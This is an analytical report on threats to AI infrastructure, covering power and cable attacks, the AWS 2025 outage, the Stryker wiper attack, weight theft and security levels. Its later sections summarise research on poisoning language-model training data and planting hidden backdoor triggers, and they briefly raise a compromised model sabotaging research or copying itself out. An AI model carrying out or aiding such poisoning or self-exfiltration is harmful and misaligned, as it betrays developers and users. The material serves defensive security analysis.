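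Ten small generators are safer than one large turbine because losing one generator removes only a tenth of the site's power. Buyers of large turbines also wait several years for delivery. The safest site keeps its grid connection as well as its own generators, provided that either can power the essential work alone.

A strike on a data centre's on-site power station mostly affects that data centre, whereas a strike on a substation may black out a city. On-site power therefore spares civilians, but it also suits an attacker who wants to stop one AI project.

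### Cuts in the Red Sea

Undersea cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents. In September 2025, damage to cables near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, slowed connections in the UAE, India and Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Undersea cables cut in the Red Sea* (2025). Companies rerouted the traffic. Microsoft warned customers of longer delays through the Middle East but said traffic elsewhere was unaffected. Semafor's *Red Sea cables damage slows internet in Asia* (2025) reported that nobody knew whether the damage was deliberate and that repairs could take weeks or months.

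An earlier cut seems to have been an unintended result of war. Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date* reports that in February 2024 a cargo ship that Yemen's Houthi rebels had attacked dragged its anchor across three cables, and that repairs took months. The Houthis denied responsibility for the damage.

A detour hardly matters to someone using an AI model, since even an extra 10,000 kilometres of fibre adds only about a tenth of a second to a round trip. Congestion is a bigger problem, because the remaining cables have to carry all the diverted traffic. A thousand-word text answer takes up only about 6 kilobytes, so a spare link of one gigabit per second could carry about 20,000 of them every second. Video and voice need far more capacity, and a network company that could not carry everything might have to give AI services priority.

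Training at a single site barely needs the international cables. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, so if the training data is already there, the run could continue for weeks with no connection abroad. Inference needs a connection to the customer for every request. A Gulf data centre that lost every route abroad could still serve local customers but not foreign ones, and selling to foreign customers is much of the reason for building AI campuses there.

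Training across several sites is less robust. But links such as Microsoft's run over land, where repairs are quicker than at sea, and training with Decoupled DiLoCo can continue if a site drops out. Few developers would have reason to split a training run across an ocean.

### Iran's threat to the Gulf cables

In October 2026 Iran threatened to attack undersea cables if the United States and Israel resumed their bombing. Two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had drawn up detailed plans, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*. A repair ship has to stay over the damaged cable and usually needs permission from the country whose waters it is in. If a repair takes three weeks and the ship cannot approach safely for three months, the outage lasts nearly four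 months.

Losing the cables through the Strait of Hormuz would have little effect on the world as a whole but a large effect on the Gulf states. Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on these cables. This is probably an overstatement, since *The Straits Times* mentions overland routes, but those may not have enough capacity for all the traffic.

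Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press President Trump not to attack. The strikes on AWS followed the same coercive logic. Iranian media have also argued that Iran would suffer less than its neighbours because its economy relies less on the internet. *What might happen if Iran makes good on threats* (Khatiri, 2026), a hostile but reasonable critique, accepts this but argues that the Gulf states are rich enough to absorb the damage, while Iran's economy has little margin for error.

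### What the attacker gains

Suppose that an attack on a data centre has an 80% chance of stopping one AI system for 60 days. An attack on the nearest substation also has an 80% chance of cutting the power, but only a 25% chance that the site's backups then fail, and engineers restore the supply after 20 days. The expected loss of the AI system is 48 days in the first case and 4 in the second. But suppose also that the data centre's outage costs the wider economy $2 million a day, while the blackout costs the surrounding city $30 million. By that measure, the attack on the data centre does $96 million of expected damage and the attack on the substation $480 million. An attacker who cares about the model would choose the building, and one who wants to hurt the economy would choose the substation. (All the numbers are invented, and a site without backup would change them considerably.)

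Deniability also attracts attackers, mainly to cables. Ships damage cables by accident well over a hundred times a year, so investigators can struggle to prove that a particular cut was deliberate. LB.ua reports that the maritime analysis firm Windward saw at least four vessels with links to Iran behaving strangely over cables in the Gulf of Oman, and that all four had switched off their tracking systems at some point in the previous month. Windward thought they might have been mapping the routes or placing explosives, but nobody has shown that they were. In another case, however, a Finnish court sentenced a Russian captain to three and a half years in prison, and a crew member to nearly three, for sabotaging two cables between Finland and Estonia. The convictions don't prove who, if anyone, gave the two men orders.

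An attacker can't easily coerce a victim while denying responsibility, because a threat works only if the victim knows whom to appease. Iran has named the cables in advance, so few people would now believe that damage to them was an accident. Missile attacks on a power grid are hardly deniable, and they carry legal risks. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over the strikes on Ukraine's electricity system.

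Attacking a cable or a grid can also backfire, because it may serve neutral countries. An Iranian outlet that Khatiri quotes warned that cutting cables could bring political and legal retaliation from those countries.

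## Shared control software

A cloud company runs many data centers with the same control programs, so a fault in one program can stop sites hundreds of miles apart, whereas cutting a power line or an undersea cable affects the places it serves. If one of these programs fails or an intruder takes it over, spare data centers may not help.

### Three sites and one control system

Suppose that a service runs at three sites, any one of which can carry all the work, and that each has a 0.1 chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose that all three depend on one control system, which has a 0.01 chance of failing. With n sites, a failure probability p for each site and c for the control system,

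chance of losing the service = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

This comes to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011, eleven times as high. The control system is ten times as reliable as any of the sites, yet it accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the service |
|---|---|
| Three sites, no shared control system | 0.0010 |
| Three sites, one shared control system | 0.0110 |
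| Four sites, one shared control system | 0.0101 |
| Three sites, each with its own control system | 0.0013 |

Adding a fourth site reduces the risk by only 8%, whereas using separate control systems reduces it by 88%. The last row holds only if the three control systems fail independently, and they may not if they are copies of one program with the same bug.

Iran's strikes on neighbouring AWS sites were a common-cause failure too, but Iran had to hit each building. An attacker who targets the control system needs to succeed only once. If the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling each of three sites and a 20% chance of disabling the control system, the chance of disabling all three sites individually is only 12.5%. The control system is the better target even though it is much harder to disable than any one site.

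### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, AWS's services in northern Virginia began to fail. Thousands of websites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. An accidental software fault caused the outage, as AWS explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

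Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, the database service that also failed in the Gulf. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a service's name into the addresses of machines that can respond. One AWS program regularly writes a new list of these addresses. Three updater programs, each in a different availability zone, then install the latest list, so the loss of one zone shouldn't stop the updates.

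That night one updater was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another updater installed a much newer list. The slow updater overwrote that list with its old one. The other updater, which was deleting lists that were long out of date, then deleted the old list even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in Virginia pointing to no servers, and the updaters could not repair it. The redundancy that protected AWS against losing a zone also made this accident possible, because the fault arose from the interaction of two updaters.

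The failure then spread to EC2, the service that rents out computers. A management program relies on DynamoDB to check each physical server every few minutes. With the database unreachable, the program gradually lost its record of which servers it controlled. Customers' existing machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on those servers. Customers who tried to start one got an "insufficient capacity" message, although the servers were working.

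The problems continued after DynamoDB was restored. The management program tried to re-establish control of all its servers, but there were so many that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this, and eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system. New machines then started without working network connections because another program had a backlog of settings to send out. Automatic health checks kept removing these machines from service and putting them back, which overloaded the checking system until it also removed working capacity. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the automatic response.

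| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Engineers trace the fault to DynamoDB's addresses |
| 2 h 37 min | They restore the addresses |
| 5 h 40 min | New machines begin to start, many without a network connection |
| 10 h 48 min | The network settings catch up |
| 14 h 32 min | The main outage ends |
| 28 h 17 min | The last affected data-analysis clusters return |

The original fault lasted less than three hours, about a fifth of the main outage. Most of the outage was spent restarting a large system whose parts all depended on one another. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, The Register blamed the loss of experienced AWS staff. AWS doesn't discuss staffing in its account, but experience matters most when there is no written procedure.

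Some of the damage reached other regions. Customers elsewhere had trouble signing in to AWS's control page. For about an hour and a half, users anywhere in the world could not use one type of login to run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because a defect made it consult the login system in Virginia. AWS's customer support moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers. A program that held account data was returning wrong information, and AWS had prepared only for it to return nothing.

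Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. A training run already under way on rented machines might also have continued if it did not need DynamoDB or replacement machines. A chatbot company that needed extra machines for the working day would have had more trouble, because the outage lasted until after 5 p.m. US Eastern time.

AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how DynamoDB failed in the same part of the United States in September 2015 and disrupted the services that relied on it. The 2025 accident is good evidence of how much an attacker could gain from disrupting one shared service, but it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could get into such a system.

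### Random failure and targeted attack

Network scientists have studied a similar problem since 2000, when Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two kinds of model network. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, which they called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a handful of hubs had a great many. The share of nodes with k links in a scale-free network is roughly

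P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

If γ is 3, as in their model, nodes with 20 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 10. Hubs are therefore rare, but much more common than in the other kind of network.

They removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change this average, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The scale-free network broke into fragments once about 18% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the most linked, compared with 28% for the network with more evenly spread links.

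Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of the real internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. They concluded that the internet tolerates accidents well but is vulnerable to attacks.

In *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005), Doyle, Alderson and colleagues replied that engineers don't build the internet that way. A router, the device that directs traffic, can handle only so much data, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so network companies combine traffic onto a few fast links. The routers in the core therefore have few connections, and the routers with many connections are at the edge, where they connect local users. Losing one of these edge routers cuts off its own users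 but hardly affects anyone else.

Doyle and colleagues tested this by comparing model networks whose nodes had exactly the same numbers of links. Engineers' constraints shaped only some of the layouts. A network based on a real academic one could carry about 118 times as much traffic as one built around central hubs, because the hubs became overloaded. Even after substantial damage, it carried more than the intact hub network. Counting links is therefore a poor way to find weak points. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reached a similar conclusion by rearranging three maps of the internet and simulating attacks on them.

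The reply is convincing about routers but doesn't fully answer the original internet test. Each node on that map was a whole network managed by one organisation, possibly with equipment in hundreds of buildings. Physically destroying such a node would take an enormous bombing campaign, but one bad instruction to the software that runs the network might be enough to remove it.

Doyle and colleagues did think the internet was fragile when a part keeps running but does the wrong thing, which they call "failing on". The internet's rules let traffic flow around a part that stops working ("failing off"), but they offer much less protection against failing on, especially if someone has hijacked the mechanisms that normally keep the network reliable.

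### Applying the theory to clouds and AI services

A cloud company's buildings and cables resemble the network that Doyle and colleagues describe, with several routes between sites and no single router that everything must pass through. The dependencies among its services look more like a network with hubs. Many AWS services need DynamoDB or the login system, while few need the service that handles call-centre queues. This is an inference from how the 2025 outage spread, since outsiders can't see all the dependencies. *Towards attack tolerant networks* still accepts the doubtful original claim about routers, but also extends the concern to DNS servers, where the concern is more plausible.

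Losing a hub can be worse in a network of services than in the model networks, because there may be no substitute for it. A message can take a longer route around a missing hub, but a program written to use DynamoDB can't switch to another database in the middle of an outage, so it stops working.

The outage also fits the idea of failing on. Two systems meant to keep the service reliable caused harm: AWS's clean-up program deleted the addresses in use, and its health checks removed working machines. More spare servers would not have prevented either mistake, but limits on what automatic programs may delete or remove could have helped. AWS is now adding such a limit to its load balancers, which distribute requests among machines.

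AI companies may share dependencies that their customers don't know about. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. SpaceX, which owns Grok, blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity at one of SpaceX's data centres. The Memphis failure may therefore also have affected Claude. Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

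Some users suggested that people had switched to ChatGPT when Claude and Grok failed. Such switching can spread failures between companies that share no equipment. Suppose three services each have 100 units of capacity and 70 units of demand. If two fail and half their users move to the third, it faces 140 units of demand and may fail as well. OpenAI's stated cause is enough to explain the September failure without this effect, but the danger will grow if more businesses set up automatic switching between AI providers.

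The coding tool Cursor used models from several companies but still had problems that morning, which it attributed to Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses should use more than one model and have fallback procedures. That is sensible, but a business with two suppliers should also check whether both suppliers rent the same building. Similarly, a developer that spreads training across several sites still has a single point of failure if one program coordinates them all.

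### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026 an attacker disabled much of the internal computer system of Stryker, an American maker of hospital beds, artificial joints and surgical robots. The attack deliberately caused, at one company, some of the disruption that the AWS fault had caused by accident. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that employees around the world could not work and went home. Kevin Lobo, the chief executive, said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive.

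The attackers reportedly used the remote-erase feature of a legitimate device-management tool, which companies use to wipe lost or stolen equipment. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that security software on the devices may not stop such a command because it comes from a trusted source. This is another example of failing on, because a system built to protect the company's data destroyed that data.

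The attack did not damage any factory, but Stryker "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks", Lobo told investors (Stryker, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Ordering and shipping stopped too. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants.

The company's medical devices kept working. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) explains that the devices ran separately from its office network, and that several of its online hospital services ran on AWS or Google's cloud. These services did not depend on the same systems as the affected factories, though Stryker owned both. Stock already at hospitals also reduced the disruption for some products.

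Stryker's first-quarter sales fell about $317 million short of analysts' estimates, though the company expected to recover most of the lost sales later. In the summer it still had a large backlog of bed orders, which Lobo hoped to get to a "manageable level" by the end of September, according to MedTech Dive (2026). In October Stryker (2026) cut its forecast of full-year sales growth from at least 8.3% to between 6.5% and 7%. It did not blame the attack for the cut, and it had also had an unrelated supply problem, so the attack's final cost is unclear.

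### What digital attacks offer

The clearest advantage of attacking shared control software is reach. In the same month that Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf, hackers whom the US government links to Iran halted operations at a company based in Michigan, far beyond the drones' range. The hackers needed no missiles or nearby bases, and one command could affect offices in many countries.

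A digital attack can also be reversible. An attacker who blocks a service without destroying its data can offer to restore the service, which makes the attack useful for coercion and perhaps less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But attackers can't always control how reversible the damage is, because a company can restore a wiped laptop, for example, only if it has a copy of the data.

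A false name may not hide a state's role in an attack for long. A group called Handala claimed the Stryker attack and presented itself as an independent activist group. Eight days later, the Justice Department (2026) said that Iran's intelligence ministry ran Handala's websites, citing Iranian internet addresses and links to the ministry's other operations. The false name still let Iran get publicity without formally accepting responsibility.

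### Why the effects may not last

An intruder can lose access at any time. Stryker's staff and outside experts removed the attacker from its systems, and a routine software update can remove an intruder nobody has noticed. A state that spends years gaining access for a future war may lose it before the war starts. Using the access can also reveal it. After the 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty automation everywhere, so nobody could have exploited the same fault the next day. The Allied bombers at Leuna, by contrast, could return to the same target 22 times.

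The effects are also hard to predict. AWS's own engineers did not foresee how a deleted address list would stop new machines from starting, and an outsider would know much less about the system. The attack might fail because of a backup the attacker didn't know about, or spread to hospitals and neutral countries the attacker wanted to spare.

Repair may take only hours because the buildings and chips survive. The main AWS outage lasted 14.5 hours, while AWS's Gulf regions were still disrupted more than eight months after Iran's strikes. An attacker trying to delay a training run by 180 days would need about 300 14.5-hour outages, even if each one stopped the run completely. Governments face the same limit when they disrupt hackers. US authorities seized four website addresses in the Handala case, but the group's website was working again a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers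 restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026).

Recovery can take much longer when there are thousands of devices to rebuild, as at Stryker, where it took three weeks. But even a short outage could be valuable to an attacker with a military aim. If an army relies on a model to sort reconnaissance images, losing it for 14 hours during an invasion might matter more than losing it for a month in peacetime. The attacker would have to keep its access secret until the invasion and hope the access still worked then.

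## Stealing or corrupting a model

The attacker who wiped Stryker's laptops made no effort to stay hidden. A more patient intruder might leave a rival's AI running in order to copy or tamper with it.

### When an attacker prefers a working target

A thief gets a working model without paying to develop it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that the thief can also run it without the developer's safeguards. The copy soon goes out of date, but a thief who stays hidden can take the next model too, while the victim keeps paying for the training. Destroying the data centre would cut the thief off from these new models.

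Tampering works only while the victim trusts the system. An army might use a model to look for missile launchers in reconnaissance images. If a strike destroyed the model, commanders would know they were missing information and become cautious. But if an intruder made it overlook one type of launcher, its reports would still look normal, and commanders might send troops into range of those launchers. The army might then have been safer without the model, even though it still finds most launchers.

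The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that by most estimates ruined about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 while showing their operators normal readings. Covert sabotage of training runs, an early step on the MAIM ladder, would exploit the same confusion about what is going wrong.

Destruction ends both opportunities and shows the victim that someone has attacked. Suppose that the access is worth s a month to the intruder, who has a chance q of losing it each month. The access then lasts 1/q months on average. If destroying the system now would gain v and cost c in retaliation, staying hidden is better when

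s/q > v − c

| | s | q | s/q | v | c | v − c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 10% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 10 | Stay hidden |
| War | 10 | 40% | 25 | 200 | 20 | 180 | Destroy |

In this invented example, war changes three of the numbers. The victim's army now depends on the system, so losing it would do more harm. Retaliation would add less to the attacker's losses because the two sides are already fighting. The victim is also tightening its security, so the attacker's access will probably not last.

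The preference doesn't always reverse. In the Second World War, the Allies worked hard to hide that they were reading German radio messages, because reading the messages was more useful to them than stopping them. An intruder who can see what an enemy's analysts are asking their model might make the same choice. One who has already tampered with the model might wait until a wrong answer would do the most harm.

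### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on protecting weights, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, months, $1 million |
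| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the same powers | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two unnamed people. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). None of this shows that anyone has stolen either company's weights.

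Since 2024, models have become more valuable and the plans for protecting them more detailed. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements for level 5. They have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research and whose best model may be worth more used inside the company than sold as a product. They expect foreign states to want to acquire such a model or stop a rival from having it. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which means starting now on buildings and chips that take years to plan.

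Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Enclaves take advantage of the weights' size, which makes weights easier to guard than most secrets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, that nobody can memorise several terabytes or pass them on in conversation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which would still work if every other defence failed.

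Suppose that a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that the outgoing link carries 1 megabit a second. Copying the model would take about 185 days even if the thief had the whole link. A thief who used only 1% of it, to avoid notice, would need about 50 years. The same link can carry roughly 20 thousand-word answers a second, which is plenty for a research team and hopeless for a popular chatbot. (The numbers are invented, and a thief who would accept a rougher, smaller copy would need less time.)

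The limit would also hinder training across several sites. The exchange between sites described earlier, which took 13 minutes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link, would take 46 days at 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks, and they accept that this might rule out training at distant sites. A developer may therefore have to choose between a training run that can survive the loss of a building and a model that is very hard to steal.

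Better security also takes time. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, a six-week delay is worthwhile when the security work cuts the chance of theft by more than about 23 percentage points. This test is crude and probably too strict, because the improvements should also protect later models.

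Companies may still spend too little on security. IAPS argues that a developer doesn't bear all the harm from a theft, since some of it falls on competitors and national security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", Free Press Journal reports.

### The poisoning study of October 2025

An attacker who can't reach the weights might try to influence them through the training data, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

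The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for each combination.

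An attack with 100 documents failed, but one with 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required the same share of training text as it did for the smallest model, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to corrupt the largest.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. A model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to users. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

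The study doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a leading model. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, while some current ones have a trillion or more. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to teach, and sabotage that is more useful to an attacker might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the full fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, and further training on clean data weakened the German trigger. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside.

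### What later studies add

That last step is hard but possible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated how much text planted on other people's web pages would get through a developer's collection and filtering. They estimated about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. A state could have the resources to do that, but the scale would give defenders more chances to notice.

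Two studies differ on whether larger models are easier to corrupt. Graf and colleagues taught small models to favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias, and models roughly ten times the size or larger kept less than 15%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) taught models that operate a computer to take a harmful action when a trigger appeared, and the effect grew with model size. With one type of trigger, the largest model (4 billion weights) took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests, compared with 13% for the smallest.

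The difference may lie in what the models learned. Fine-tuning can correct a general bias because the bias affects ordinary answers, but it doesn't train the model to ignore a trigger that never appears in clean data. Hu and colleagues' main results also required about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, although far smaller amounts still had a weaker effect. With another type of trigger, even the largest model took the action on only about a tenth of the requests.

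Making a model worse at everything is harder than planting one hidden behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage follows a power law in the poisoned share of the data:

damage ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If an attacker plants a fixed number of documents and the developer collects 20 times as much clean text, ε falls to a twentieth. With a at an invented 0.8, the damage falls to about a eleventh. General sabotage therefore becomes more expensive as training sets grow, while the cost of a hidden trigger may hardly change.

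Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes poisoning as a low-cost way to sabotage a rival. That is fair for poisoning that plants a narrow trigger, but the attacker can't easily tell whether the poisoning worked until the rival releases the model. Poison on the public web can also end up in the attacker's own models, unless the attacker's developers know exactly what to remove.

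### Hardware and staff

IAPS's experts were also concerned about equipment altered before delivery. Tampering could affect cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips, and each supplier may assume that another has checked them. Many data centres rely on some parts made in China, so China could tamper with those parts or stop selling them. IAPS recommends that governments map this dependence and shift production elsewhere.

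Chips can also leak secrets through their power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against this, and outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. Thiergart and colleagues say commercial AI chips fall short of what level 5 requires, partly because their makers don't plan for an attacker who can physically reach them. New protections take years to design into a chip, so a developer that waits for evidence of an attack won't have them for several more years.

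A limit on outgoing data can't protect what RAND calls "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, because staff can remember them. An engineer can easily remember why a training method worked, even though no one could memorise the weights. A thief who learned the method would still have to pay for the training, but could use the method on every later model.

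Fewer people with access means fewer chances to recruit one. Suppose that a foreign service has a 0.1% chance each year of recruiting any given employee. With 500 people who can copy the weights, the chance that it recruits at least one is 39%. With 50 it is about 5%. If copying also needs two people's approval, the service must recruit two of the 50, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. (The numbers are invented, and the last one is optimistic, because a recruit might help to bring in a colleague.)

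Thiergart and colleagues propose both measures, along with five tiers of vetting and monitoring. They doubt private vetting can be good enough without government help. They also treat the developer's own AI as an insider, since a compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems. Two-person approval would not help much if both people relied on the same model to check the request.

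Developers can't learn from attacks they never hear about. IAPS gives the example of OpenAI, which didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the hacker was acting alone. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, and better sharing of information about incidents came second. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, but neither of these recommendations is especially self-serving.

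### Why corruption is harder to repair than an outage

Engineers can tell when a service has gone down and when it is back, but a corrupted model may pass every ordinary test. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks, so the scores did not reveal the hidden behaviour.

Backups help only if they date from before the corruption. The work lost is

time of discovery − time of the last copy the owner can trust

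Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every day and keeps the last 30. An intruder alters the training run on day 40, and engineers notice on day 100. All 30 copies date from after day 70, so they all contain the change. If the developer also keeps one copy a month, it can return to day 30 and lose 70 days of work. But if engineers can't tell whether the intruder arrived on day 40 or day 20, the developer has to start again. If a missile had destroyed the building on day 100 instead, the developer would have had to find new chips, but it would have lost at most a day's work as long as the latest copy was stored elsewhere.

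If an attacker changes the finished weights on a server, engineers can replace them from a clean copy within hours. Poisoned training data is much harder to undo, because the developer has to find a few hundred documents among billions and may then have to retrain the model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues warn. Further training on clean data might remove the behaviour the poisoning caused, but nobody could be sure without knowing what triggers it.

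*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoint integrity. It advises developers to plan for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

### Provenance, signatures and known-good copies

Provenance checks record where each piece of training data came from and who has handled it. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), want these records to follow data from its arrival to its effect on the weights. A developer that discovers a bad source can then work out which models used it. But keeping such records without slowing the machines is difficult, and knowing where a web page came from doesn't show that its contents are harmless. Thiergart and colleagues would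 quarantine outside data until software and people had checked it, though they admit that current detection methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker.

A digital signature can be used to detect tampering with the finished file. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signature only confirms that the file is the one the developer approved, so it doesn't help if the developer unknowingly signed a poisoned model. Irregular describes a similar check for software, in which chips can produce cryptographic evidence of which code they are running.

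Signatures also depend on sound cryptography. According to ProtoThema, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some existing encryption. Nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries affect the methods developers use to sign weights, but a developer that plans to rely on a signature for years should be ready to replace it.

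A known-good copy of a model is one the owner has reason to trust, and it should be stored where an intruder on the main network can't change it. The owner should keep copies from several dates, along with the code and data records needed to repeat the training. The owner should encrypt the copies in case someone steals one.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

The most ambitious defence is a building designed from the start to run finished models in secret. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes one that would meet level 5, using three main techniques.

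Partitioning divides the system into separate areas, so that an intruder who takes over the machines that receive requests doesn't also reach those that hold the weights. Links called data diodes let data pass between areas in only one direction. In a typical diode, one side has a light source and the other only a detector, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. The third technique, formal methods, uses mathematical proof to show that a component follows its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is one reason RAND would leave out every feature the building doesn't need.

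RAND says operators could build such a centre now with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues set a later target of 2028 or 2029, but they also want to protect research and training. Those need constant changes to the software, so a centre that only runs finished models can be far simpler.

The design would also be awkward to use. RAND lists limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access among its constraints, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects rather than general use. In a related design exercise, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) accepted delayed and intermittent service, custom-built equipment and very few people on site. An intelligence analyst might accept waiting an hour for an answer, but such delays would make the system unusable for an air-defence crew.

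The design protects less well against some other threats. Authorised users could still copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which American agencies warned about in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Proofs about the surrounding software also cannot show what a model learned in training. If someone poisoned the model before it arrived, the building's security would protect the hidden trigger along with the rest of the weights.

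## Choosing what to protect

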